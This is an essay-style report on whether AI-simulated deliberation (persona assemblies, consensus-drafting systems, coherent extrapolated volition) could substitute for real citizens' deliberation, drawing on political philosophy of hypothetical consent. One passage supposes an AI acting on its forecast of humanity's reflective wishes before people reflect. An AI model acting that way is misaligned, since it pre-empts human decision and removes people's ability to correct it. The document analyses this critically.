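# Simulated human deliberation as a substitute for actual human deliberation

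## What it means to simulate a deliberation

Simulated deliberation is the use of a computer model to work out what people would say or conclude if they thought a shared question through together, while some or all of those people are absent. Researchers have tried it on subjects including nuclear power, climate policy and tax. Some of them hope to preview a public discussion cheaply, and a few writers have suggested that a good enough model could replace it. Whether it could is partly a technical question about accuracy and partly a philosophical question, which is clearest when the model's accuracy is beyond doubt.

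The perfect forecast case is a hypothetical in which a government plans to pick 150 citizens by lot and have them spend six weekends on a disputed policy. They would hear and question experts, argue in small groups and vote. An AI system predicts that they would vote 96 to 54 in favour, and the prediction is certain to be right. The government cancels the assembly and enacts the policy.

By assumption, the country gets the policy the assembly would have chosen. The forecast could also include every speech, every change of mind and the reasons in the final report, so that no information is missing. But the 150 people never met, so the 54 never put their case to the 96, who never had to answer it. The question is what, if anything, is lost without that meeting.

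Versions of the puzzle predate language models. A blog post on Nate Silver's election forecasts, *do we want to be able to predict an election result*, asked what the point of voting would be if predictions were 99.999% accurate. Isaac Asimov had earlier written a story about a computer that needed only one data point to settle an election. RealClearMarkets' *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue* (2026), an opinion piece, traces the story to the 1952 US presidential election, whose result the UNIVAC computer correctly predicted from early returns.

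An election forecast, though, predicts choices that voters are about to make anyway, and the count soon shows whether it was right. A forecast of a deliberation predicts views that people do not yet hold and might form only after weeks of reading and listening. If the government cancels the assembly, there will be no result to check the forecast against. The perfect forecast case avoids this difficulty by assuming that the forecast is accurate, but any real system would face it.

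### What people do when they deliberate

In actual deliberation, people exchange reasons on a shared question and form or revise their views before a decision. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, summarises what political theorists have traditionally required of it: participants need relevant information, they must be able to speak and be heard on roughly equal terms, they should aim at the common good rather than strategic advantage, and the outcome must be traceable to what they said. On this account, a decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it, so adding up preferences is not enough.

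Deliberation does not require agreement. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) uses "meta-consensus" to mean a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations bear on the options. Two people can share this understanding and still vote on opposite sides, so a tally of 96 to 54 does not show whether the two camps understood each other.

Most organised deliberation happens in minipublics, such as citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, studies and discusses a question. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive information and discuss a question. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), support for resuming construction among panel members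 who chose a side was 57.0% before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion session.

The three days may have changed participants' views a lot even though the last two figures suggest no change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The organisers did not release individual records from the later surveys, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. A model could therefore match the final percentage while getting every individual's reasoning wrong, which is one reason to ask which parts of a deliberation any simulation reproduces.

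### Three forms of simulation

Nearly all current attempts to simulate deliberation use a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can produce a likely answer to a question or a likely reply to an opening argument. Users steer it with a prompt, the text they supply at the start. One common kind of prompt contains a persona, a description of a real or invented person whose answers the model should imitate. A persona can be as brief as an age, a sex and a region, or it can run to many pages.

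The first form of simulation models particular individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults, surveyed them, and had an AI voice interviewer talk with each of them for about two hours. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and some of their survey answers, and told it to answer the remaining questions as that person would. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 72.8% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the time.

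People gave those answers alone, on a questionnaire. To forecast a deliberation, a model must also predict what each person would think of the others' arguments, and the match on survey answers gives no evidence that it can. The extreme case of this form is an emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's thinking and perhaps to have experiences of its own. Nobody has built one. Philosophers discuss emulations because they can then assume the simulation is as accurate as anyone could ask for.

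The second form is the simulated assembly, in which several personas talk to one another. Jang and colleagues drew on 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and put them in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question. In each of three rounds, every persona received the full transcript so far and added one contribution. The researchers polled the personas before the debate and after each round, and kept the answers out of the transcript. Flechtner reviews a similar design with five agents and two rounds, which researchers ran 1,980 times on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. No citizen takes part in either procedure, and people influence it only beforehand, through the model's training text, the statistics behind the personas and the researchers' choice of question.

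Jang and colleagues set two conditions that a simulated assembly must meet before it can represent a population. The personas' opinions must be distributed across demographic groups as they are in the population, and the personas must respond to one another in ways that shape their conclusions. The second condition is easy to overlook because a transcript of polite replies and changed minds looks like deliberation whether or not the replies caused the changes.

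In the third form, people take part and a machine does the drafting. A consensus statement is a short text written to win the agreement of as many members of a group as possible. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that produces one in six steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph of opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit.
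2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model, trained to predict how strongly a given person would approve of a given text, scores every draft for every member.
4. A formula combines the members' scores into one score for the group. In the main version it takes the average.
5. The system selects the draft with the highest group score.
6. The members rate that draft, along with drafts from other batches or versions of the system, on a seven-point scale.

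The forecasting happens in steps 3 to 5 and determines which drafts are shown to the participants, who do not talk to each other. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) describes a later version of the procedure, like that of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in which members also criticize the draft in writing and the model revises it. Even then, members do not see each other's opinions or criticisms, only the model's summary of where they might agree.

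The table sets out who performs each of the four acts that make up a deliberation.

| | Stating a view | Hearing others | Revising | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deliberation | People | People | People | People |
| Emulated individuals | Model, from what people have said about themselves | Model, if the simulation includes it | Model, if the simulation includes it | Model |
| Simulated assembly | Model | Model | Model | Model |
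| Machine-drafted consensus statement | People | Nobody directly; people read the model's draft | Model redrafts, in later versions after people criticise | People rate the drafts that the model's forecast has selected |

"Simulated deliberation" therefore covers cases that have little in common. One could object to a simulated assembly because no citizen said anything, but that objection doesn't apply to the consensus procedure, where every member wrote a paragraph and judged the result. Someone who thinks the value of deliberation lies in facing one's opponents will find both inadequate.

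### Outcome value and procedural value

Four flatmates need to repaint their kitchen. One of them knows the others well and is sure, correctly, that they would settle on green after an evening of argument, so she paints it green while they are away. If green suits the room, the decision has outcome value, which is the value a decision has because its result is good or correct. The other three may still be annoyed that she left them out of a decision about their shared kitchen, and a better shade would not placate them. If their complaint is sound, the decision lacks procedural value, which is the value a decision has because of how it was reached and by whom, apart from how good the result is.

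If the forecast is perfect, the policy is the same with or without the assembly, so any value the assembly would have added is procedural. Some readers will conclude that there was none, just as some flatmates would not mind. The comparison is limited because a kitchen is a small matter among friends, while a government can compel strangers to obey. That difference might make the procedure matter more, but it might also make the result matter more.

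The side effects of deliberating don't fit neatly under either heading. People who spend six weekends on a policy may come away better informed, or more willing to accept a decision they voted against. Cancelling the assembly loses these benefits too, but a government could try to provide them in other ways, such as classes or public meetings. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) draws a similar distinction among six values that democratic institutions serve, some of which are instrumental (useful for achieving something else) and some of which are not.

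### What a simulation might be for

A government could use a forecast of 96 to 54 in different ways. It might enact the policy at once. It might instead ask the 150 members before the simulation whether a model may represent them, and then let each of them correct the model's output on their behalf. Or it might give the forecast to the assembly on the first morning as one more document to debate.

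In the first use, the simulation replaces people, and a worked precedent exists that needs no language model. In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) proposed that everyone should still vote, but that a statistical model should then estimate what each voter would have preferred if fully informed. He illustrated this with a survey that asked 2,194 people in the United Kingdom how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and tested their political knowledge with six questions. The model compared better and worse informed people with similar backgrounds, then estimated how each respondent would have voted with a perfect score and an unchanged background. Support for remaining in the Union rose from 49.4% to 54.5%, enough to reverse the result among those respondents. In a referendum run this way, the second figure would decide the outcome. Voters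 would still state a view, but the model would adjust for what they didn't know, without their learning anything or hearing from one another. Ahlstrom-Vij calls the proposal radical and incomplete, and claims only that it deserves further study.

In the second use, the simulation represents people with their permission. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens", digital stand-ins that represent individual or group preferences in civic processes. A digital representative is a model that acts for one particular person in a collective decision. Jarrett and colleagues consider it a good representative if putting it in the person's place would, in expectation, lead to equivalent outcomes from the decision procedure. This standard measures accuracy. It does not cover whether the person agreed to the arrangement or could end it, which is what matters to many critics.

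In the third use, the simulation informs people who then decide for themselves. Jang and colleagues think language models may be better suited to surfacing arguments for people to inspect than to standing in for a public, though they had no benchmark for testing the first use directly. Flechtner similarly distinguishes between models as tools that extend human reasoning and models as agents whose contributions count in their own right. The demands on accuracy therefore differ between uses, since a simulation that produces one good argument nobody had thought of is useful here even if its vote count is badly off.

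### Why advanced AI raises the question

AI systems already have to settle questions of value in ordinary use. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Leike (2023) gives the examples of whether to refuse a request for a racist joke and what to tell someone who asks about abortion. He expects harder questions to follow, such as which research to pursue or which drugs are safe enough to approve. A natural instruction for a powerful system is to do what humanity would want on reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea into a proposal for what such a system should aim at.

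But the reflection has not taken place, so the system must estimate how it would turn out, and the instruction doesn't require it to wait for people to do the reflecting. More accurate forecasts make the case for waiting look weaker. The system could act on its forecast first, and any reflecting people did afterwards would take place in a world it had already changed. This is the perfect forecast case with everyone in place of the 150 citizens, and whatever the system has the power to do in place of the single policy.

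A forecast of what humanity would want on reflection would also be harder to check than a forecast of what an assembly of 150 would conclude. A government could in principle hold a few such assemblies and compare them with the predictions, but nobody can convene the people that "what humanity would want on reflection" refers to, who know more and reason better than any actual assembly has.

Four views recur in this report. On the substitution view, a sufficiently faithful simulation can replace actual deliberation, so the government in the perfect forecast case has omitted nothing that affects the decision's standing. On the participation view, part of the value of deliberation exists only if the people concerned take part, however accurate the simulation is. On the authorisation view, a simulation can count as people's own act if they authorise it and can inspect, correct or reject it. On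 the advisory view, simulations may inform human deliberation but have no authority of their own, so the government may read the forecast but must still hold the assembly.

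## The case for letting a simulation stand in

The substitution view draws much of its support from two proposals about how an AI system should settle questions of value, one by Yudkowsky (2004) and one by Leike (2023). Neither man endorses the view outright, but both give reasons why someone who respects people's judgement might act on a forecast of that judgement. Some of those reasons also apply to the government that cancelled its assembly.

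### Acting on wishes that people have not formed

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond, believes it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

A person's present wishes can mislead a helper even when the person has the facts right, because people also have wishes about what kind of person to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition,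 because the man Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.

Coherent extrapolated volition extends this from Fred to humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, describes the changes to an individual as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more reflectivity (greater self-knowledge and some extra self-control). Growing up together adds something like deliberation. Yudkowsky argues that the AI must model how people affect one another, because nobody develops their views in isolation.

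Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove disagreements that come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would disown. For the rest, he rejects a simple majority vote and looks for strong agreement among predictable, consistent wishes, with no strong opposition. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a firm, consistent one held by 10%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and the AI should leave options open when people's future choices are unpredictable. If humanity has no coherent wishes, the AI should fail safely rather than make up an answer. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsiders the weighting rules and decides that they might not belong in the starting design.

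He includes everyone in the extrapolation because he would advise others to do the same. If terrorists were about to program a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, he would tell them to consult a wiser version of everyone rather than trust their present convictions. They would presumably tell him the same, so he follows the advice himself. Any list of moral principles he wrote into the system would give his own errors a permanent advantage.

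Yudkowsky allows much less extrapolation among humans. In his view, a friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. This is because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other lives "for their own good". A forecaster with perfect accuracy and no urge to meddle would have neither defect, so this part of the essay helps the substitution view most.

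The rest of the essay gives less support to the case for substitution. Yudkowsky writes that a coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it differed from them. He thinks of it as emergency first aid for civilisation, to be used first to find out what system people would want in its place. He expects direct voting to take over as people's actual decisions come closer to their volitions. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. So he would let an AI act on the forecast on a vast scale, but he denies that the forecast gives anyone a reason to defer to it.

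### Leike's simulated minipublics

When Leike was at OpenAI, employees there wrote the policy on what its chatbot could say, and they often disagreed about the details. He thought technology companies were mostly making such choices on their own, and that commercial incentives would determine them unless someone built a better process. A public body could write general principles for a model, but it could not judge every example developers use to train the model on those principles. Leike estimates that a reasonably representative minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A chatbot raises millions of value questions, and some need a provisional answer within minutes.

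His process has four stages. In the first, paid workers pick out chatbot conversations that raise questions of value, such as politically sensitive topics and grey areas in the content policy. They leave out conversations about mathematics and plain matters of fact.

The second stage is an actual deliberation. People from varied backgrounds study the questions with the help of AI assistants, discuss them with one another, and explain how they reached their decisions. The organisers record all of it. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike prefers this to demographic labels because people in the same group often disagree.

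In the third stage, developers train a language model on the recordings to imitate each participant when given that participant's background. The model is meant to learn how people with different histories ask questions, answer one another and settle on a view, as well as what they decide. Leike suggests asking participants how well the imitation represents them, and comparing the decisions of simulated minipublics with those of real ones. He considers the second test closest to what matters, but it is also the most expensive because it requires holding a real minipublic.

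The model works alone only in the fourth stage. Copies of it, each with a different background, debate a new question, and a rule combines their views into an answer. Leike doesn't specify the rule. The copies might argue until they find a compromise, hold an ordinary vote, or use quadratic voting, which lets a minority put extra weight on the issues that matter most to it. Real voters could undermine this system by trading votes, but a simulation can prevent that.

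Leike's proposal differs from cruder schemes in that its model would at least learn from recordings of people who really disagreed. The forum post *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis* proposes that voters each submit a set of principles for an AI. OpenAI's GPT would then stage a debate between two of the submissions, merge them, and repeat until one set remained. For the demonstration, GPT wrote the submissions itself, on behalf of five groups that included millennials, conservatives and environmentalists. In the debates, each side politely requests additions and the other agrees at once, and the environmentalists never get a turn. The post concedes that GPT did little more than pool the ideas.

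As an example, Leike imagines a button beside each chatbot answer that lets a user object to it. Pressing it starts a simulated minipublic on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user can read the debate or join in. If the verdict goes against the chatbot, the case can go to human reviewers and then into the chatbot's training.

This scheme still requires a lot of actual deliberation. People deliberate to produce the recordings, and again whenever the organisers check the simulation against reality. They must also deliberate again when public values shift, because Leike wants the model to represent the values people hold now. He describes the proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but he would wait for people to change their minds before recording them again, and he accepts that this would limit moral progress to human speed. He also says that important decisions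 should always involve people, and that his proposal is a much cheaper approximation of democratic institutions, not a replacement for them.

His other disclaimers are fairly severe. He says that the ideas are his own and not necessarily his employer's, that he is not a social scientist, and that the proposal does not meet all of his criteria. He lists as a major drawback for legitimacy that people do not really take part and that the process relies on technology most of them do not understand. If a decision turns out badly, investigators can read the debate and repair the system, but there is nobody to blame. The people in the recordings also have far more influence on the results than anyone else.

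Whether a simulation is an acceptable stand-in depends partly on what it would replace. In the perfect forecast case, the government cancels a meeting that 150 people were about to attend. Leike's simulated minipublics would mostly replace a company employee, or nobody, on questions that no assembly was going to discuss. Someone could welcome these simulations and still object to cancelling the assembly. His proposal makes a good case for simulating deliberations that would not otherwise happen, but it only indirectly supports full substitution. He also mentions a more ambitious long-term version, in which an AI much smarter than any human, but closely aligned with one particular person, deliberates in that person's place.

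### The argument in premises

The substitution view needs a claim that neither author quite makes, about why deliberation is valuable in the first place. With that claim added, the argument is short:

1. Deliberation adds value to a decision by revealing people's considered judgement, and in no other way.
2. A faithful simulation reveals the same considered judgement.
3. Therefore a faithful simulation adds the same value to a decision as actual deliberation does.

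Considered judgement here means what people would conclude if they had good information, had heard the opposing arguments and had taken time to think. The conclusion depends on the words "and in no other way". If deliberation is also valuable for reasons besides revealing considered judgement, the conclusion is only that a simulation can supply that part of its value.

The first premise is more plausible than it may look. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of group discussion, describes deliberation as benefiting democracy mainly by refining the "public will" that democracy turns into policy, as participants move towards the attitudes they would hold if they had unlimited information. On this description, deliberation is a way to find out what those attitudes are, and people do not usually insist on one method when another gives the same answer. A country that replaces hand counting of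 ballots with an equally accurate machine loses nothing that voters care about.

One might object that a considered judgement, unlike an uncounted ballot, does not exist until someone has deliberated. A defender of substitution can reply that there may already be a fact about what people would conclude, just as it is already true that a glass on a shelf would break if it fell. Whether there is always a single such fact is a separate dispute.

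The defender can also ask the critic what the 150 citizens would have added by meeting. The critic can answer that they would have caught errors, brought out the minority's best arguments and exposed weak reasons, and so reached a better considered judgement. But the perfect forecast already takes these improvements into account. The critic must then argue that meeting has procedural value, and explain what that value consists of.

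### Reasons to prefer the simulation

If the argument works, it shows only that a simulation is as good as the real thing. Defenders can add practical reasons to prefer a simulation, most plainly cost and speed. Leike calculated in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, produced text at about one two-hundredth of the cost of paying the fastest typist the US minimum wage. A dollar would pay for a simulated discussion that would take people tens of hours. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, likewise describe citizens' assemblies as expensive and difficult to scale. Cost is a strong reason to use a simulation when the alternative is no deliberation, but a weaker one when a government has already set aside money for six weekends of deliberation.

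A more theoretical reason comes from the political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll. He argues that democratic reform faces a trilemma between participation, deliberation and political equality. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on systems that help people find common ground, says the three often trade off against one another. A minipublic chosen by lot gives its members time to deliberate and every citizen an equal chance of a seat, but hardly anyone takes part. In a referendum everyone can take part and every vote counts the same, but most voters will not have studied the question. Open meetings let anyone join the discussion, but equality suffers. The *Deliberative Polling synopsis* notes that public hearings tend to draw few people and that vocal, unrepresentative minorities often dominate them.

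The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar tension, between the quality of small-group discussion and the reach of mass participation, as the central problem that AI promises to address, "with varying degrees of credibility". A large enough computer could model every adult in the country, give each of them the same hearing, and let them argue for as long as it took. But this resolves the tension only if being modelled counts as taking part. If it does not, the simulated assembly has less participation than a minipublic, which has 150 participants. The trilemma therefore cannot independently support the substitution view, because the solution assumes that being modelled counts as taking part, which is the point in dispute.

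Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) also want the will of humanity to steer powerful systems, including governments and firms. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, they hope to do this with technology for deliberation, which institutions already use and which they expect AI to improve. One can therefore take the problem of scale as seriously as Leike does and respond by helping more people deliberate.

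Simulation might also represent people who cannot attend. Someone who works weekends, looks after a relative or is seriously ill will probably decline six weekends of meetings, but a model could still argue their case. Leike goes further and suggests that his process could include the perspective of groups with no members at all, such as an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes the novels of Greg Egan. But he warns that the model may always perform worse on very unusual views. The people whom assemblies most often miss may also have left little for a model to learn from, which makes the benefit to them less certain.

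Finally, simulated participants do not get tired over several weekends of meetings, and nobody can talk over them. Tessler and colleagues mention unequal voices as a failing of real assemblies, though better organisation can deal with some of this. *Deliberative Distortions?* reports that how much some participants dominate a discussion depends on how organisers design it, so there is reason to try improving the design before turning to simulation.

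This benefit also conflicts with the claim that the simulation matches real deliberation, so defenders of substitution can't claim both about the same result. Suppose two confident speakers would have swayed the real assembly's vote. A faithful simulation has to include their effect, which makes it no fairer than the assembly. If the designers remove the effect, they are predicting what a better assembly would have decided, and no real assembly could confirm that prediction. Leike says that making simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they represent would also make the simulation less faithful.

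### Two precedents

Long before language models, democratic theorists were reasoning about what people would think if they deliberated. In a 1991 book quoted in Democracy Journal's *Can we deliberate please*, Fishkin claimed that his polls show what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to weigh the issues. *Considered Opinions*, a paper on deliberative polling in Britain, describes the aim as a glimpse of a "hypothetical public" much better informed and more engaged than citizens usually are.

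The use of samples in actual deliberation helps the substitution view. When 500 people deliberate in a country of 300 million, the organisers infer from them what everyone else would have thought after deliberating. Anyone who accepts that inference already accepts a forecast for nearly the whole population. The substitution view extends that forecast to the remaining 500.

Researchers also use the results of deliberative polls as a standard. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has conducted more than 150 of these polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used the opinion changes in four large US polls as a "normative benchmark" for the influence of language models. In an experiment, 4,088 people discussed 65 policy proposals with six models, and their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of the poll participants. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' influence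 was broadly desirable. That interpretation makes sense if deliberation matters mostly for the opinions people end up with, which is close to the first premise.

In each of these cases, however, the forecast starts from people who did deliberate. Because they were selected at random, there is reason to expect that other citizens would have reacted similarly, and statisticians can estimate how far off the sample is likely to be. A model's forecast has no comparable backing until someone tests it against a real deliberation. Perfect accuracy would remove that difference, but a simulation still would not give everyone a chance of being chosen, which Leike himself says is part of a minipublic's appeal.

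Fishkin's recommendations also weigh against replacing actual deliberation. In a reply to the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who opposes giving minipublics the power to decide, he defends a "deliberative macrocosm", in which deliberation spreads to the wider public. He admits that this solution to the trilemma is elaborate and expensive. It includes Deliberation Day, a proposed holiday on which citizens everywhere would meet to discuss the issues before a national election. If knowing what the public would think were enough, a single good poll would suffice and the holiday would be a waste of money. His counterfactual reading therefore supports using a forecast as evidence of considered opinion, but he still wants the public to deliberate.

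The other precedent, the political philosopher Robert Goodin's *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), does not require people to meet. Because millions of people cannot all talk to one another, Goodin proposed moving much of deliberation inside each person's head, where citizens would imagine themselves in the position of others and weigh what those others might say. If imagined opponents can partly replace real ones, physical presence matters less than defenders of assemblies tend to suppose, and a language model trained on a great deal of text might simulate those opponents better than most citizens can imagine them.

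But in Goodin's proposal a citizen does the imagining, may change her mind as a result, and then votes. A woman who pictures how a new road would affect the farmer whose land it crosses gives his interests some weight in her own judgement. In a simulated assembly, a model does the picturing for her, and her judgement stays as it was. Goodin's idea therefore gives reasonable support to a model that helps her imagine the farmer's side, but almost none to a model that reports what she would have concluded and casts her vote. She may also imagine the farmer wrongly. Talking to him could correct her, but neither private reflection nor a simulation does so by itself.

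### The premise in dispute

Some critics attack the second premise. They doubt that simulations match real deliberations closely, or that people would reach one particular conclusion for a simulation to match. Others accept that a forecast is right but question whether people are bound by what they would have agreed to. Many critics object even in the perfect forecast case, where the simulation is assumed to be accurate. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions because parts of the process have value apart from the results they produce. It therefore rejects the first premise, that deliberation adds value to a decision only by revealing considered judgement. The paper does support using language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold their leaders to account.

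## Whether people are bound by what they would have agreed to

Suppose the policy in the perfect forecast case is a new tax, and a woman refuses to pay it because nobody asked her. The government could answer that the assembly would have approved the tax. If its model also covers her, it could add that she would have come to support the tax after six weekends of study. She can accept both claims and still say that she hasn't agreed to anything.

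Her answer is the participation view's first argument against substitution, that predicting people would agree does not mean they have agreed. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Philosophers were arguing about what hypothetical consent can justify decades before anyone thought of simulating a citizens' assembly.

### A contract nobody signed

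Much of that argument concerns John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing basic principles for their society while temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and convictions, so that nobody could choose rules to favor themselves. He called this the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a hypothetical perspective that people can adopt when reasoning about justice.

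The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), granted that such people would choose Rawls's principles, but asked why their choice should matter to people who never made it. He argued that an actual contract is a reason in its own right. If a man signs a bad bargain because he has miscalculated his interests, his signature is still a strong reason to hold him to it. A hypothetical contract provides no such reason, because in Dworkin's view it is "no contract at all", not even a weak one.

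Dworkin's example is a poker game in which two players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One suggests abandoning the hand. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player can truthfully say that his opponent would have agreed to abandon the hand if anyone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this remark has force only because abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only someone with money at stake would object. If the winning player could show that it was unfair, he would not also have to excuse breaking an agreement, because he never made one.

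Sometimes a predicted agreement doesn't even suggest that the terms are fair. The winning player might have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play and would have given in to anyone who insisted. If he had actually given in, he could not complain of duress afterwards, but since nobody asked him, he can say that he was lucky.

The same could be true of a forecast of 96 to 54. Some of the 96 might vote yes because it is the sixth weekend and they want to go home. Under the voting rules of a real assembly, their votes would count whatever their motives. A forecast of those votes gives the government much less to rely on, since the members have neither made a decision nor formed a considered opinion.

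Dworkin also objects to holding people to what they would have agreed to in different circumstances. A man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for that price on Wednesday just because he would have accepted it on Monday.

A similar problem arises when the hypothetical person knows more than the actual one, as a simulated citizen is supposed to. This matters because a defender of substitution might dismiss the example on the ground that its hypothetical seller knows less than the actual owner. Suppose the painting is a forgery worth $20, and a dealer who knows this offers $100 because he likes the frame. The owner, who believes it is genuine, refuses. He is making a mistake, and he would accept if he knew the truth, but it still seems wrong for the dealer to take the painting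 and leave $100 in its place.

Dworkin does allow that hypothetical agreement can draw attention to a separate argument that the terms are fair. Rawls had defended the original position in a similar way, arguing that people already accept the conditions built into it or could come to accept them. Dworkin did not object to hypothetical reasoning in general. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that both men used it in their accounts of justice.

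After cancelling the assembly, the government could publish the predicted report and invite people to judge its reasons. Good reasons would support the tax, but if an opponent answered the report's reasons, the government would have no case left. By contrast, someone who refutes every argument for the winning side in a referendum still has to accept that it won.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The best reply to Dworkin is probably the philosopher David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), which defends hypothetical consent against two objections. One is Dworkin's. The other is that consent is a power, such as an owner's power to let someone use her property, and a power has its usual effect only when its holder exercises it, just as nobody deserves a medal because they would have won the race under other conditions.

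The other objection is that hypothetical consent never does any work of its own. Applied to an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented to it.
2. The patient would have consented because of her reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
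4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's reasons.
5. So the consent she would have given does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch is willing to grant the fourth step but denies that the fifth follows. The patient might have consented out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible exactly when she would have consented, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent explains why it is permissible better than any single reason does. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but a biologist explaining its effects may only need to know that it dissolves.

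He thinks this reply works less well when the imagined condition is that the person is rational. Asking what a rational citizen would accept already involves asking what good reasons there are, so the agreement adds little. Forecasts of deliberation can have the same problem. Asking what people would decide if they reasoned perfectly is closer to asking which policy is best, so their predicted agreement adds less than a forecast of what 150 particular people would decide after six weekends, which is about those people.

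Enoch asks why people want actual consent in order to find out when hypothetical consent can replace it. Hypothetical water does not relieve thirst, but something hypothetical may meet other needs. He finds two concerns behind the value of autonomy. Non-alienation is the concern that a person's life should follow their own deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that they should have the last say on matters that are theirs to decide.

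He tests the distinction on five patients who need blood. Some are Christian Scientists, who refuse transfusions on religious grounds, and others refuse only because they are afraid of needles.

| Patient | Response to a transfusion | Concern at stake | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would consent if awake | Neither, seriously | Permissible |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse if awake | Neither, seriously | Permissible |
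| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse if awake | Non-alienation | Problematic; unsure whether permissible |
| Awake, afraid of needles | Refuses | Sovereignty | Problematic; unsure whether permissible |
| Awake Christian Scientist | Refuses | Both | More problematic than the awake patient afraid of needles; unsure whether permissible |

Enoch treats an unconscious patient who is afraid of needles differently from an unconscious Christian Scientist, though both would refuse treatment if awake. Hypothetical consent in its simplest form cannot explain the difference. He argues that the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal and wants to remain someone who refuses, while the other patient might gladly be rid of his fear. Enoch therefore looks at what people would accept under conditions that bring out the desires they endorse and filter out some of those they don't.

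Sovereignty can be at stake even when a person's deep commitments are not. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter holding on to it because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to having the salt, but the decision is his, and once he has insisted, it makes no difference that he would have chosen otherwise under better conditions. He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy non-alienation but never sovereignty.

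In one of Enoch's cases, a committed Christian Scientist is unconscious, but if he were awake he would panic at the thought of dying and ask for a blood transfusion. His request would conflict with his beliefs, and Enoch isn't sure which should count. A simulated assembly could raise the same problem. A simulated citizen might abandon a lifelong principle because the rest of her group disagreed. Even if the forecasters predicted her behaviour perfectly, they would still have to decide whether her vote or her principle represents her.

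### Who gets to decide

Enoch doesn't think his defence of hypothetical consent helps governments much. He believes people care about both kinds of autonomy in politics, but he is especially confident about sovereignty, and he calls accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A dictator whose laws suited everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator, though Enoch allows that the fit would count in the arrangement's favour.

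The woman refuses to pay, but on this account a perfect forecast could show her that the tax fits her own deep commitments. That might give her less reason to regard the tax as alien, but it would not show that she or anyone representing her had decided to impose it.

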